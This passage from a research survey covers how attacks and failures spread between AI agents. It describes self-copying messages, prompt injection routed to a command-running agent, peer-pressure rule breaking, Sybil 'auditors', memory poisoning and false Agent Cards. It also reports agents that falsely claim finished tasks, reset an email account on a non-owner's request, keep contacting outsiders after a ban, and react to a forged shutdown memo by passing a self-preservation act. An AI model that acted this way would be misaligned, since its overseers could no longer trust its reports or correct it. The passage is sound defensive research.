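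Messages also changed as they spread. After several meetings, a text promoting American dominance had turned into remarks about the agents' dependence on a type of computer, which were still spreading but no longer promoted the original idea. Messages containing an instruction to copy them word for word changed less. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss in *Thought Virus*, where a hidden bias planted in one agent weakened as it travelled through the network but did not disappear.

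Papadopoulos and colleagues stopped the spread almost completely by adding a short paragraph to the new agents' standing instructions, warning them that they might encounter patterns of thought that try to spread themselves. None of the tested messages then took hold, and in many cases the warned agent persuaded the infected one to clean its files. The researchers also tried to breed messages that could overcome the warning. They tested more than 150 on Claude Haiku 4.5, and none spread beyond one meeting, according to *AI Agents Can Infect Each Other*, a commentary on the work.

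The warning is well suited to this attack because the messages contain open requests for agents to copy them. Xie and colleagues' notice about a data source contained no such request, so even a warned agent might well have repeated it. Warnings can also make some models less willing to follow unusual but harmless instructions from other agents.

Other conditions limited the spread. Agents with coding tasks often focused on them and forgot to pass the message on. Agents were also more suspicious when the researchers presented the exchange as social media. On a simulated social network with other posts competing for attention, the breeding method produced no message that spread well through text alone. More capable models were not always more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action messages, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to them as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

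Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the current risk limited. Breeding a message takes effort, and the result may fail on another model. The agents in many teams also share one computer, so an attacker who controls one agent already has access to the machine and gains little by infecting the rest. The risk would grow if companies gave important permissions to agents that outsiders could reach only through several other agents.

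### Steering an instruction to a powerful agent

The refund team's deployer reads nothing from outside the team. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied whether an outsider could reach such an agent through the other agents on its team.

In one experiment, the attacker could send the team ordinary requests and read its final answers, but could not see the messages between agents. Using only the answers, the attacker worked out which agents were on the team and which reported to which, with an average accuracy score of 0.94 out of 1. The attacker then placed an instruction on a web page or in a file that one agent would read, and worded it so that each agent along a chosen route would treat it as a normal handoff until it reached an agent that could run commands.

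Liang and colleagues tested three frameworks, five arrangements of agents, three models, two kinds of task and two attack goals, running each of the 180 combinations 50 times. One goal was to make the last agent do something irrelevant but harmless, and the other was to make it do something harmful, such as deleting files. The attack succeeded in 40% to 78% of runs, depending on the set-up. Two existing attacks designed for single agents never got any team to take a harmful action.

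The attack depended on the attacker knowing the route. When the attacker instead had the first agent send the instruction to every agent, the harmful version succeeded in only about 5% to 6% of runs on average in four of the five arrangements. This result applies to an attacker who needs one particular agent to act. It is consistent with the finding that false claims spread well when every agent reads everything, because a false claim only has to be believed and doesn't have to reach an agent that can carry out a command.

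The attack also achieved its goal in 17 of 20 scenarios on two popular applications, GPT-Researcher and TradingAgents. The attacker could revise the text up to ten times per scenario, so 17 of 20 is not a success rate per attempt. In two of the three failures, the false content ended up in a saved report that no agent read again. In the third, the software converted the attacker's text into a table of numbers, which left little room for an instruction. Both obstacles came from how the application handled data, not from an agent noticing the attack.

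Liang and colleagues built a defence called T-Guard, which gives each agent a trust score based on what it has read and which agents it hears from. Agents with low scores lose access to risky actions. The researchers report that T-Guard blocked 94.8% of attacks, but this figure includes every attack that failed, and about 52% failed in the same set-up without any defence. T-Guard cut the success rate from about 48% to 5%, so it stopped roughly nine out of ten attacks that would otherwise have worked. The test used GPT-4o, the most resistant of the three models even without the defence.

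### Following colleagues that break a rule

Failures can also spread by example. The security company Check Point tested this with an agent that was completing a report for a finance team. The agent needed a file from a folder that its instructions told it not to open, so the correct response was to report the problem and ask for help. Before each step, the agent read a message board with updates from ten teammates. Laurmaa explains in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* that only the tested agent ran on a language model, and that the researchers had scripted all the teammates' messages.

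In some runs, teammates tried to persuade the agent to open the folder. In others, they promised to obey the rule and later reported that they had reconsidered and opened the file, without giving reasons or asking the agent to do the same. The two series of runs had different starting rates, so each result should be compared with the starting rate of its own series.

| What the teammates did | Agent opened the folder | Rate without this influence |
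|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the restriction no longer applied | 11% | 33% |
| Argued that the benefits outweighed the cost | 9% | 33% |
| Asked the agent to return a favour | 17% | 33% |
| One teammate reversed its position | 48% | 33% |
| Four teammates reversed their positions | 74% | 44% |
| Eight teammates reversed their positions | 98% | 44% |

Direct arguments made the agent more likely to obey the restriction, while watching others change their minds made it less likely. Laurmaa suggests that an agent can easily recognise open pressure, whereas a reversal looks like a sign of new information. The agent's explanations for opening the folder give this some support, because they cited an unverified message saying that the restriction had been lifted. The agent may have taken the reversals as evidence that the message was true, rather than deciding to break a rule because others did.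 Repeating the test without that message would help separate these possibilities.

The agent opened the folder more than 400 times after at least one teammate had reversed, and it never mentioned a teammate as the reason. In about 90% of these cases it gave no explanation. An investigator who read only that agent's log would therefore miss the teammates' influence, which researchers can detect only by comparing many runs.

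The 98% figure comes from a scenario that the researchers had adjusted so that the agent would break the rule about half the time to begin with. An agent that almost always obeyed might be much harder to sway. The researchers also used a single model, as @IT's *「AIは仲間がルールを破ると自分も破る」 違反率98％の実験結果が人間過ぎた* (2026) points out. In a follow-up, messages from agents that had really broken the rule were as influential as the scripted ones. That makes a chain reaction plausible, but the experiment still measured the messages' effect on one agent at a time.

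TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes an AE Studio test in which direct requests worked better. Nine coding agents had to repair a pricing service while protecting a secret key. A forum with 24 other agents held the solution, but the coding agents had to hand over the key and run a setup program to get it. They gave up the key in 15% of 181 trials and ran the program in 24%, compared with 2% and 0% on ordinary forums. One model, GPT-6.1-Sol, refused every such request in 50 trials.

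The two tests differ in what the agent stood to gain. AE Studio's forum offered help that the coding agents needed, while the agent's teammates in Check Point's test mostly offered arguments. AE Studio also threatened some agents with replacement if they failed, and 34% of them ran the program, compared with 19% of those not threatened. The results are therefore compatible, and neither shows that direct pressure generally helps or hurts an attacker.

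Adding another pressure on an agent does not always make it more likely to break the rules. In an experiment by researchers at NYU Abu Dhabi, McGill University and other institutions, agents faced up to three pressures: a colleague's advice to skip a procedure, a memory of past exceptions, and a superior's order to act first and seek approval later. 송 (2026), in *승인은 나중에 받자” 부추기자…AI 에이전트, 기밀정보 무단 공개*, reports that the agents disclosed confidential information without permission in 16.5% of cases with no pressure, 60.1% with two pressures and 50.3% with all three. These figures do not isolate the colleague's influence.

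According to Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę*, researchers at Stanford and Georgia Tech tested pairs of unscripted agents. Each agent had to review its partner's work over ten tasks, and could approve it only after seeing the complete log. But the logs averaged 5,289 characters, and an agent could send at most 1,000 per turn. The agents also earned points for judging the work correctly, and most of it was correct, so following the rule meant losing points. Across ten models, pairs ended up breaking the rule together in 94% of task sequences.

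Only some of the rule-breaking spread from one agent to the other. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the most common pattern (62.5%) was for one agent to break the rule first and the other to follow after seeing it rewarded. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the partners openly agreed to break the rule in 90% of attempts. With Claude Opus 4.6, both agents usually decided to ignore the rule without discussing it (68%). This last pattern could arise from two similar models responding in the same way to the same incentive, although it looks like a cascade in the final count, and separating the agents would not prevent it.

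### How a team's structure affects the spread

An early comparison suggested that hierarchical systems contain failures best. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested six systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The researchers made one agent in each system faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages. The systems wrote code, solved mathematics problems, translated sentences and judged the quality of texts.

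| Structure | How agents communicate | Fall in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A higher agent directs or judges agents that also talk to each other | 5.5% |
| Flat | All agents talk to each other | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

Huang and colleagues also found that the teams scored about five points higher than a single agent when no member was faulty, but one faulty member could bring them down to the single agent's level or below. Performance fell most on code, by 22.6%, compared with only 4.7% on translation. This is probably because a single error is more likely to break a program than to ruin a translation.

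Newer results appear to show the opposite. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, teams with a central agent were the most exposed. The table shows their results averaged over the three frameworks and three models.

| Arrangement | Harmless diversion succeeded | Harmful action succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Star (all agents connect to a central one) | 67% | 61% |
| Tree (agents report upwards in branches) | 65% | 57% |
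| Ring (a chain that closes on itself) | 61% | 53% |
| Chain | 59% | 49% |
| Mesh (many direct connections) | 55% | 48% |

Where the failure starts can explain much of the disagreement. Xie and colleagues planted the same false claim either in the central agent or in one of the workers. The claim reached every agent in both CrewAI and LangGraph when it started in the central agent. When it started in a worker, it reached 16% of agents in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph, because it could spread only if the central agent accepted it. A central agent can therefore protect the team from a faulty worker, but it can also spread a failure to every agent.

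In Huang and colleagues' hierarchies, the faulty agent was a debater or a problem solver, and another agent produced the final result. In their linear systems, the faulty agent was the one that wrote the code. The experiment therefore did not test what happens when the agent at the top of a hierarchy fails. Liang and colleagues' attacker, by contrast, chose a route to a powerful agent, and central agents were good relays.

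"Hierarchy" also covers different ways of working. Huang and colleagues attribute the resilience of their hierarchies to a higher agent that receives several answers to the same question, so it can detect when one is wrong. The refund team's planner is also at the top of a hierarchy, but it receives only one report from each specialist. Redundant answers may have protected Huang and colleagues' hierarchies more than the chain of command did.

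Factors other than the team's structure also affect how often attacks succeed, and they often matter more. In Liang and colleagues' tests, the average success rate of the harmful attack ranged from 48% to 61% across structures, and across models from 46% with GPT-4o to 62% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In Xie and colleagues' tests, CrewAI and LangGraph both used a central agent, yet disguised claims succeeded about twice as often or more in LangGraph. The experiments on intercepted messages also gave inconsistent results about which structures resist attacks best.

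Huang and colleagues tried telling every agent to challenge the messages it received, and adding an inspector to review and correct messages. In the two most vulnerable systems, combining the two recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance. In Xie and colleagues' test, by contrast, reviewers failed to stop the false notice. The kind of error may explain the difference. A reviewer can often find a bug by reading the code, but cannot tell from the project's files alone that a notice about an outside data source is out of date.

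### Why the estimates disagree

The experiments start at different points. Xie and colleagues found 100% spread for a claim that was already in an agent's trusted instructions, while the attacker in Liang and colleagues' experiments first had to deceive an agent from outside. That agent passed on the harmful instruction in 74% of attempts on average, and the whole attack succeeded in 54%. If the runs behind these two figures are comparable, the success rate rises to about 73% when only the attacks that got past the first agent are counted.

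The experiments also differ in how much effort went into making the failure spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues bred their messages to spread, using the same models they then tested, and Liang and colleagues tailored theirs to each agent's role. Huang and colleagues' faulty agents made mistakes that other agents might overlook, but nobody designed those mistakes to persuade the next agent to repeat them. Their drops of 5.5% to 23.7% measure how well teams cope with bad work from one member and should not be used to estimate what a determined attacker could achieve.

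The estimates also depend on whether and where agents save the false claim or instruction. Agents in the experiments were unusually free to interact with one another. In the chain experiment, they usually had little to do when they were activated and were already connected to a partner. Agents on a real network may be too busy to pass anything on, but they can also have far more contacts. Researchers have already seen one message spread through six live agents.

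## Attacks staged on live networks of agents

The six agents that passed on one message were part of an internal Microsoft platform, where over 100 agents, each acting for a person, had been talking and trading for weeks. *Red-teaming a network of agents* (Microsoft Research, 2026) describes four attacks that researchers staged there. Two other exercises from 2026 attacked agents that kept running for days or weeks. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents. The startup Emergence ran eight simulated worlds of ten agents each and attacked them during the runs, according to the business outlet Inc. Russia.

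| | Microsoft Research | Shapira and colleagues | Emergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Over 100 on one platform | Six on two chat servers | 80 in eight separate worlds |
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 variants | Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Seven, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 |
| What agents could do | Post, message, send money, trade | Send email, edit files, run any command | Work for pay, vote, build tools |
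| Length | Weeks of activity before the attacks | Two weeks | 16 days in most worlds |

### What a live test gains and loses

In most laboratory experiments, the agents meet for the first time and stop existing when the task ends. The agents on Microsoft's platform had conversation histories and scores based on one another's votes, so an attacker could exploit another agent's good reputation. Live agents also have working tools, so their mistakes have consequences. One of the six agents in Shapira and colleagues' exercise cut off its own access to email. Long-term memory also lets an attack take effect after the attacker has gone.

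Researchers cannot repeat a live test under the same conditions, because agents that have seen an attack may remember it and warn others. This happened on Microsoft's platform.

Live tests also tend to lack controls. Microsoft Research states that testing agents in isolation could not reproduce any of its four attacks, but it reports no comparison with isolated agents. Parts of the attacks would be easy to test that way, for example by asking a single agent for its owner's private data and seeing whether it reveals it.

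These exercises are good evidence of what can happen on a working network, but they don't give a base rate either. Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to show that serious vulnerabilities exist, which takes only one example, and did not try to estimate how often agents fail. Microsoft Research gives counts for single episodes but not the number of attempts behind them.

### The message that went round in a circle

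On Microsoft's platform, a timer wakes each agent every few minutes, so agents act without waiting for a person. As a safeguard, agents vote on each other's contributions, and a low score restricts access to certain tools. The platform also limits tool use and makes agents wait 30 minutes between posts.

The researchers started the spreading attack by sending one agent a single message framed as a game. Each player was to fetch private data from its owner's wallet, send it back, and pass the instructions to another agent. The attacker did not need to impersonate anyone in particular and fabricated only the game.

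All six agents in the test group complied, and each chose the next recipient itself. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then it had caused over 100 language model calls, all charged to the victims' owners. The attack also used up resources that the agents might have needed for other work.

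Papadopoulos and colleagues measured a success rate of about 50% per meeting for their bred messages. At that rate, six successes in a row would happen in less than 2% of attempts, compared with 53% at a success rate of 90%. So the six agents were probably much more compliant than those in the "mind virus" experiment, unless Microsoft's researchers needed many tries. The platform included agents running on GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, but Microsoft Research does not say which models the six used.

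Each agent forwarded the message to only one other agent (d = 1 in the branching model), so the cascade could continue but not grow. The result shows that a message can sustain itself among live agents, but not that it would have taken over the whole platform.

### A smear with 299 comments

For the smear, the attacker manipulated an agent with a good reputation into posting a false warning that another agent was behaving suspiciously. The attacker then nudged a few more agents to upvote the post and add supporting comments. The votes made the post more visible, which brought more comments, and agents began to invent evidence, with some claiming that the target had been "probing for access permissions". In total, 42 agents wrote 299 comments.

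In this case, the warning came from the reputable agent's own account, so a signature on it would have been valid, but the agent's owner had neither written nor approved the post. The attacker used the agent's reputation without forging its name, and nothing in the thread linked the warning to the attacker.

Of the 42 agents, the one that posted the warning wrote 108 of the comments, and the others averaged fewer than five each. Some of the others took part because the attacker had nudged them, and not every agent agreed with the accusation. One called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes. Low scores restrict access to tools on this platform, so a smear could in principle cause both the target and its defenders to lose access to some tools, though Microsoft Research does not report that this happened.

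The other two exercises produced similar behaviour. Shapira and colleagues found agents sharing libellous claims with each other. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports that agents in one of Emergence's worlds accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" one of their number. The three exercises used different models and rules, so the smear is less likely to have depended on a quirk of Microsoft's platform.

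### Three auditors who vouched for one another

The next attack targeted agents that verify requests before acting on them. The attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names, which required only the normal sign-up. Each contacted the victim about the same invented audit, using different words, and named the other two as colleagues who could confirm it. If the victim asked either colleague for confirmation, the answer would also come from the attacker.

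This is a Sybil attack that combines a false position of authority with a fabricated audit. The victims treated the three identities as three independent sources when they amounted to only one.

Many agents complied. One, which had heard from all three auditors within eight seconds, replied with a structured report that named five real agents it had been messaging, summarised each conversation, and included timestamps and message counts. Another worked through a checklist and disclosed its earlier interactions. A third ran a function that added the attacker's text to the agent's standing instructions. This response is potentially the most damaging because the text could keep influencing the agent after the conversation ended.

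The attacker fabricated an audit, and one agent falsely told the auditors that it had already completed the verification. The system's logs contained no record of this verification.

Other agents refused, and some identified the trick. One wrote, "A chorus is not a credential," and another called it "social engineering by consensus". Microsoft Research does not say how many agents were in either group or report responses by model, so it isn't clear whether the agents that resisted were running on newer models or had learned from earlier attacks.

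### The intermediary that rewrote the request

In the last of Microsoft's attacks, the attacker wanted personal data held by a target agent it never contacted. It sent one message to an intermediary agent, saying that the intermediary was the target's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about the target's setup and report back.

The intermediary rewrote this message, adding its own friendly introduction and expanding the short instruction into a questionnaire. Over five messages, the target disclosed its owner's disability accommodation, medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact. The intermediary passed all of it to the attacker. Neither the target nor the intermediary's owner knew that an attacker was involved.

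The intermediary believed the fabricated assignment and approached the target under its own name, as a helpful colleague normally would. Lupinacci and colleagues saw something similar when an agent deceived by a document passed on a harmful command as ordinary delegated work. In this attack, however, none of the attacker's wording reached the target, so a filter looking for a known malicious message would have found nothing in the intermediary's conversation with the target.

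The intermediary's friendlier wording may have made the request more persuasive, but to establish this, the researchers would have needed to send the attacker's original request directly to similar targets and compare the results. The intermediary clearly helped to hide the attacker, because the target's own records identify only the intermediary. An investigator would have to trace messages across the network to find the source.

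Similarly, agents elsewhere on the platform sent the attacker summaries of other agents' private messages, in one case within seconds. Other agents forwarded fake security alerts to their owners, so the attacker reached people it had never contacted.

### Warnings that spread

A few agents began to defend the network without being told to. One had only a generic instruction to protect its owner's private data, but over time it started posting frequent warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post. Agents later echoed the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before, and new agents picked up the more cautious norms before facing any attack.

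The echoed language is decent evidence that the manifesto influenced other agents. It is harder to judge how much the manifesto protected them, because Microsoft Research does not report refusal rates from before and after it appeared. Agents that had already been attacked might also have become more careful without it. In a controlled experiment, researchers would show the manifesto to half of a group of new agents and then attack all of them.

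Protective norms also spread through the same forum as the smear, which was written as a security warning. Agents that have learned to repeat warnings may become harder to rob, but could also be turned more easily against an innocent colleague. Only the agents that asked for evidence behind a warning would be safer from both theft and manipulation of this kind.

### Who counts as the owner

Shapira and colleagues built their six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging services, tools and long-term memory. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual machine and an email account, and took most of its instructions through the chat service Discord. It could run any command on its machine and edit the files that held its own operating instructions. OpenClaw's developers warn in their security guidance against giving untrusted people direct access to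 an agent's chat channels, so the exercise tested a riskier setup than they recommend.

The agents were less independent than this suggests. A timer prompted them every 30 minutes to look for work, but people still initiated most of their actions, and the agents often asked for detailed instructions even when told to act on their own. The exercise is therefore better evidence of what people can persuade an agent to do than of how failures spread between agents, although Shapira and colleagues include the spread of unsafe practices from one agent to another among their eleven case studies.

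An agent in this position must judge from a chat message whether the sender is its owner. Shapira and colleagues warn against mistaking the identity a service displays for verified authority. Shapira (2026) notes on the project's website that some of the researchers impersonated owners. The published findings include vulnerability to identity spoofing and the partial takeover of a system.

Posing as the owner could do more harm here than a forged release order would in the refund team. If the deployer obeys a forged order, it publishes one faulty form. An OpenClaw agent can rewrite its operating instructions during a conversation, so if it accepts an impostor once, the impostor could change how it treats everyone afterwards, including the real owner.

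Several agents obeyed people who were openly not their owners, so attackers did not always need to impersonate anyone. This supports the suspicion, raised by the TAMAS results, that agents may carry out many harmful requests no matter who makes them.

### The secret that Ash said it had dealt with

In one case, an agent obeyed the wrong person and reported more success than it had achieved. Natalie, a researcher who did not own the agent Ash, asked it to keep a fictional password secret. Ash agreed within limits, then revealed that the secret existed but not what it was. Natalie asked Ash to delete the email containing the password.

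Ash had no tool for deleting emails. It suggested some partial solutions, and when Natalie kept pressing, it looked for others and found that it could reset the whole email account on its machine. It called this a "nuclear" option and asked twice whether to go ahead, and Natalie approved both times. Ash then reset the account, announced that the reset was complete, and lost access to its mail.

Before doing something drastic, Ash twice asked the person making the request for confirmation. It did not consult its owner, Chris, even though the email account had been set up for Ash's work for Chris. The confirmations gave no protection because the requester had no authority over the account.

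The announcement was also misleading, because Ash had disabled its local email program but had not properly verified that the secret was gone. Shapira and colleagues report several cases in which an agent said it had finished a task when the system's state showed it had not. Some agents, for example, claimed to have deleted confidential information that remained accessible.

In a team, such a report would be fabricated state even though no attacker had asked for it. If the refund team's coder falsely reported that it had removed customers' card numbers from a test file, the planner would probably record the job as done and let other agents share the file. The agent on Microsoft's platform that claimed to have completed the audit made the same kind of false report. In both exercises someone was pressing the agent for a result, which may have contributed, but neither tested whether agents make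 fewer false reports without that pressure.

Some attacks on the six agents failed. Shapira counts six safety behaviours alongside ten vulnerabilities. Ash refused the hidden instructions in at least 14 variants of a prompt injection, but it gave in to a person who made a request openly and patiently repeated it.

### Eight worlds under attack

Emergence, which helps small businesses build AI applications, released the results of *Emergence World 2* on 15 September 2026. In seven of its worlds, all ten agents ran on the same model, while the eighth mixed several models. According to La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*, the agents had more than 120 tools, access to real news, and weather synchronised with New York's. They could change their world's constitution if 70% of the living agents agreed.

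The experiment was therefore a simulation with some live data, and closer to a laboratory test than the other two exercises. Its advantage is that it tested different models against the same planned attacks over a long period. Most of the attacks never took place in the world running on Grok 4.3, because all ten agents ran out of energy and the world ended on the fourth day.

The phishing attack came in three waves between the fourth and seventh days. First, an unknown sender sent the agents a link to a malicious page. The agents then received a similar message that appeared to come from another resident. In the last wave, the malicious instructions were in the message itself, so the agents did not have to open a link.

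Inc. Russia reports that agents in all seven remaining worlds recognised the threat and warned others. Some still kept interacting with the malicious content, and in several cases they saved it to long-term memory as useful technical information. According to 24 Канал's *Чат-боти створили власну мову й приховують свої розмови від спостерігачів*, which relies on a Euronews report, agents in the phishing test leaked information, transferred funds, damaged databases and drew in other agents. These worlds would have scored well on an evaluation that only tested whether agents could identify the message as dangerous.

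On the tenth day, every agent saw a forged memo from the world's administrator. It claimed that people were preparing a law to shut down advanced AI systems, including the agents' own world. The memo combined impersonation with fabricated state, and the reaction to it cascaded. Within 78 minutes, agents in the Gemini world passed an act to preserve their legacy. Over the next five days they adopted several more constitutional amendments, one of which abolished the central bank.

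In every world that received the memo, some agents acted on it or repeated it before anyone checked it, as Techno-Science also notes. Several agents in the DeepSeek world then investigated and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version kept circulating. The agents running on Claude took two days to refute the memo publicly, and by then they had built up their own body of discussion about the invented threat.

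This test was hard because the forged memo reached every agent at once and appeared to come from the official source, so believing it was not obviously a mistake. But abolishing a central bank is a large step to take based on one unverified memo, and the agents in the DeepSeek world showed that checking was possible.

A third attack let agents read other agents' private memories. None of the eight worlds resisted all three kinds of attack, though the Grok world's result is partly due to its ending early.

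The agents developed expressions that the researchers struggled to follow, so a person reading the logs for signs of an attack could have missed a great deal. The share of messages the researchers could not understand approached 55% in the Gemini world, reached 50% in the GPT world and exceeded 40% in the Claude world, but almost always stayed below 5% in the Qwen and Mistral worlds, La Nación reports. Some of this jargon was about checking facts. In the mixed world, "cold read" came to mean an independent check to settle a dispute.

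The Claude world also showed how hard it can be to remove a goal that agents share. Its agents decided, without any attack, to contact people outside the simulation, and four people replied. The agents kept trying through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in their standing instructions. When the researchers cut off outside contact, the agents took a collective "vow of silence", and messages between them fell by about 81% even though they had orders to keep working. If agents took up an attacker's goal in the same way, correcting their instructions might not be enough to make them drop it.

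Emergence ran each world only once and warns against using the results to estimate frequencies. The single runs also limit comparisons between models, because agents in a second Gemini world might have ignored the memo. In the mixed world, some configurations that had performed dozens or hundreds of harmful actions a day among copies of themselves performed almost none. The other models could have restrained them, or the drop could be due to chance.

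### The address that an agent revisited 46 hours later

About 46 hours after the phishing attack ended, one agent tried to open the malicious link again. The address was still in memory, so the attacker did not need to send a new message. Techno-Science points out that someone checking straight after the attack could have concluded that the problem was over.

A test therefore has to run long enough to catch such delays. Suppose an agent that has stored a malicious address has a 2% chance of reopening it each hour. A test that stops 12 hours after the attack would miss the event 78% of the time, and a 48-hour test would still miss it 38% of the time. The true hourly rate is unknown. Even if the seven worlds had been identical trials, one occurrence in seven would be compatible with a rate between 0.4% and 58% per world.

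Controlled experiments suggest that delayed effects are not rare. *MemoryDojo* found them in a single agent's memory, and *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) in agents that handle email and calendars. In the second study, researchers built up a five-day working week of ordinary memories for each agent, then delivered 16 attacks by email or calendar invitation. The agents saved the malicious content in 98% of cases on average, and it later took effect in 60%.

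The 60% is higher than the rates per task in *MemoryDojo*, but the two are hard to compare because this experiment tested only one harmless request per scenario, with no active defence. Unlike in the live exercises, the researchers reset the agent's memory to the same clean snapshot before each attack, so it had realistic memories but didn't remember earlier attacks. Microsoft's researchers could not have done this without erasing weeks of their users' shared history on the platform.

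How an agent treats its memories also affected the results. The attack was less effective against ExpeL, a memory system that presents past experience as examples rather than established facts. This fits what happened in Emergence's worlds, where the malicious content caused the most trouble once agents had saved it as useful technical information.

A dormant memory entry may be unrelated to the task in which it takes effect. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) uses 200 simulated workspaces, modelled on systems such as OpenClaw, in which the attacker's goal appears only in the agent's memory file and the user's request and working files are unrelated to it. Someone investigating a strange action would find nothing wrong with the request or the files, and would have to search the agent's memory for an entry saved days earlier.

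## Weaknesses and incidents reported in deployed systems

Researchers planned every attack on Microsoft's platform, on the six OpenClaw agents and in Emergence's worlds. Reports about commercial products and real companies vary more in what they establish. Some show only that a product has a weakness, others show that a researcher carried out an attack, and a few show that somebody outside the test was harmed. A high severity score isn't evidence that an incident occurred, because it mainly measures how easy an attack would be and how much damage it could do.

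| Reported case | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| False descriptions of agents on the public web | A weakness in how agents choose one another, and 28 questionable descriptions |
| Forged records in agent software from Amazon, Google and Vercel | Weaknesses in products |
| Malicious requests passed between internal agents | Weaknesses in products, and demonstrated attacks |
| Amazon Bedrock's multi-agent feature | Demonstrated attacks on a sample application |
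| Coding agents on their developers' own projects | Demonstrated attacks on live projects |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | An attack on a real company, with no outsider directing the agents |
| An espionage group's use of Claude | Hostile use of agents that the attackers ran themselves |

### How an Agent Card attracts work

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, is an open standard that lets agents from different organisations find one another and delegate work. An organisation advertises its agent in an Agent Card, a file that it usually publishes at a standard address on its website. To delegate a task, an orchestrator fetches the cards of candidate agents and chooses an agent without human review.

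*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, November 2026) examined how an attacker could abuse an agent's card. A card has 14 fields, eight of them mandatory. Most are for ordinary software, such as the version number, the accepted formats and the login method. But a language model reads the agent's name, description, skills and the organisation behind it as free text, in the same context as its own instructions.

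Suppose the refund team's planner needs an outside agent to translate the form. An attacker registers a cheap domain and publishes a card for a translation agent, claiming unmatched accuracy. If the planner chooses that agent, the attacker joins the team without compromising any of its existing members, receives the text to be translated, and can send back anything. An attacker could also break into a trusted company's website and replace its card.

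Publishers can sign their cards, but the protocol does not require it, and an attacker can validly sign a false description of its own agent.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues distinguish ten kinds of manipulation.

| Purpose | Manipulation | What the card contains |
|---|---|---|
| Getting chosen | Indirect injection | Direct orders to the orchestrator |
| | Ranking manipulation | Exaggerated or unsupported claims of quality |
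| | Evaluator manipulation | Requests for a favourable verdict from an automated checker |
| Misrepresenting abilities | Skill deception | Skills that differ from what the agent really does |
| | Skill chaining | Skills that look harmless separately but are dangerous together |
| | Out-of-context skills | Skills that do not fit the agent's purpose, such as a weather agent that trades cryptocurrency |
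| Avoiding detection | Unicode tricks | Look-alike characters or unusual encodings |
| | Context pollution | A malicious instruction buried in irrelevant text |
| | URL pivot | A web address that leads somewhere unexpected |
| | Metadata gaps | Missing or contradictory details |

### A survey of 310 cards

The researchers probed 36.1 million internet domains to find out what real cards contain. They found 310 valid cards, about one per 116,000 domains. Two people labelled each card independently and then settled their ten disagreements, all over whether a card was benign or suspicious. The final labels were 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious.

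The card of a cryptocurrency analysis agent, for example, included a claim of "94.7% accuracy" and a statement that "Einstein should be the top recommendation" when someone asks for this kind of agent. A human reader would probably dismiss this as advertising, but an orchestrator could treat it as an instruction.

The 28 questionable cards make up 9% of the total, but the labels describe only the text of each card. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many agents attack their customers. An honest company may write a boastful card, and the labels would miss a malicious agent whose card is flawless. The survey covered only cards at the standard public address, but orchestrators can also get cards from curated registries or from their operators, so it cannot show how many cards companies use internally.

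The researchers also did not test whether a false card misleads an orchestrator. They cite a laboratory study by Deshmukh, Rajurkar and Mamidwar in which manipulated cards redirected orchestrators to an attacker's address. As with Mao and colleagues' false labels, an agent with a false card might win a task without controlling the outcome, but an outside attacker would already have seen the task.

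### Checking a card before using it

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues propose SECCARD, a program that checks a card before the orchestrator reads it. It first rejects files that lack mandatory fields. Ordinary code then checks for warning signs such as invisible characters, private network addresses and skills that do not match the description. A separate language model, the judge, labels the card benign, suspicious or malicious. The judge has no tools or memory, so a malicious card cannot make it do anything beyond mislabelling the card.

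The researchers compared nine models as judges. Besides the 310 real cards, they used 60 benign cards and ten altered copies of each, one for each kind of manipulation. The table gives results for five of the models.

| Judge | Questionable real cards flagged | Benign real cards flagged | Altered cards caught | Unaltered originals flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 1.7% |
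| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 88.0% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 100% | 46.5% | 56.8% | 26.7% |

GPT-5.5 caught 97% of altered cards with a 1.7% false-alarm rate, but that rate reflects only one false alarm in 60 cards. Among the real cards, it flagged 25 questionable ones and 14 benign ones, so 36% of its alarms were false. If only one card in 100 were questionable, the same error rates would make about 85% of its alarms false. An operator would then have to review many harmless cards by hand or turn away many honest agents.

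The choice of judge mattered even more on 260 invented cards, where the share caught ranged from 92% with GPT-5.5 to 26% with Mistral Nemo. Ranking manipulation was especially hard for the weaker judges to detect, probably because it resembles normal marketing. All these figures are for the judge alone, without the rules in ordinary code. The attackers also did not adapt their cards after seeing SECCARD's verdicts, and the researchers leave testing such attackers to future work.

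### Tool calls that no model made

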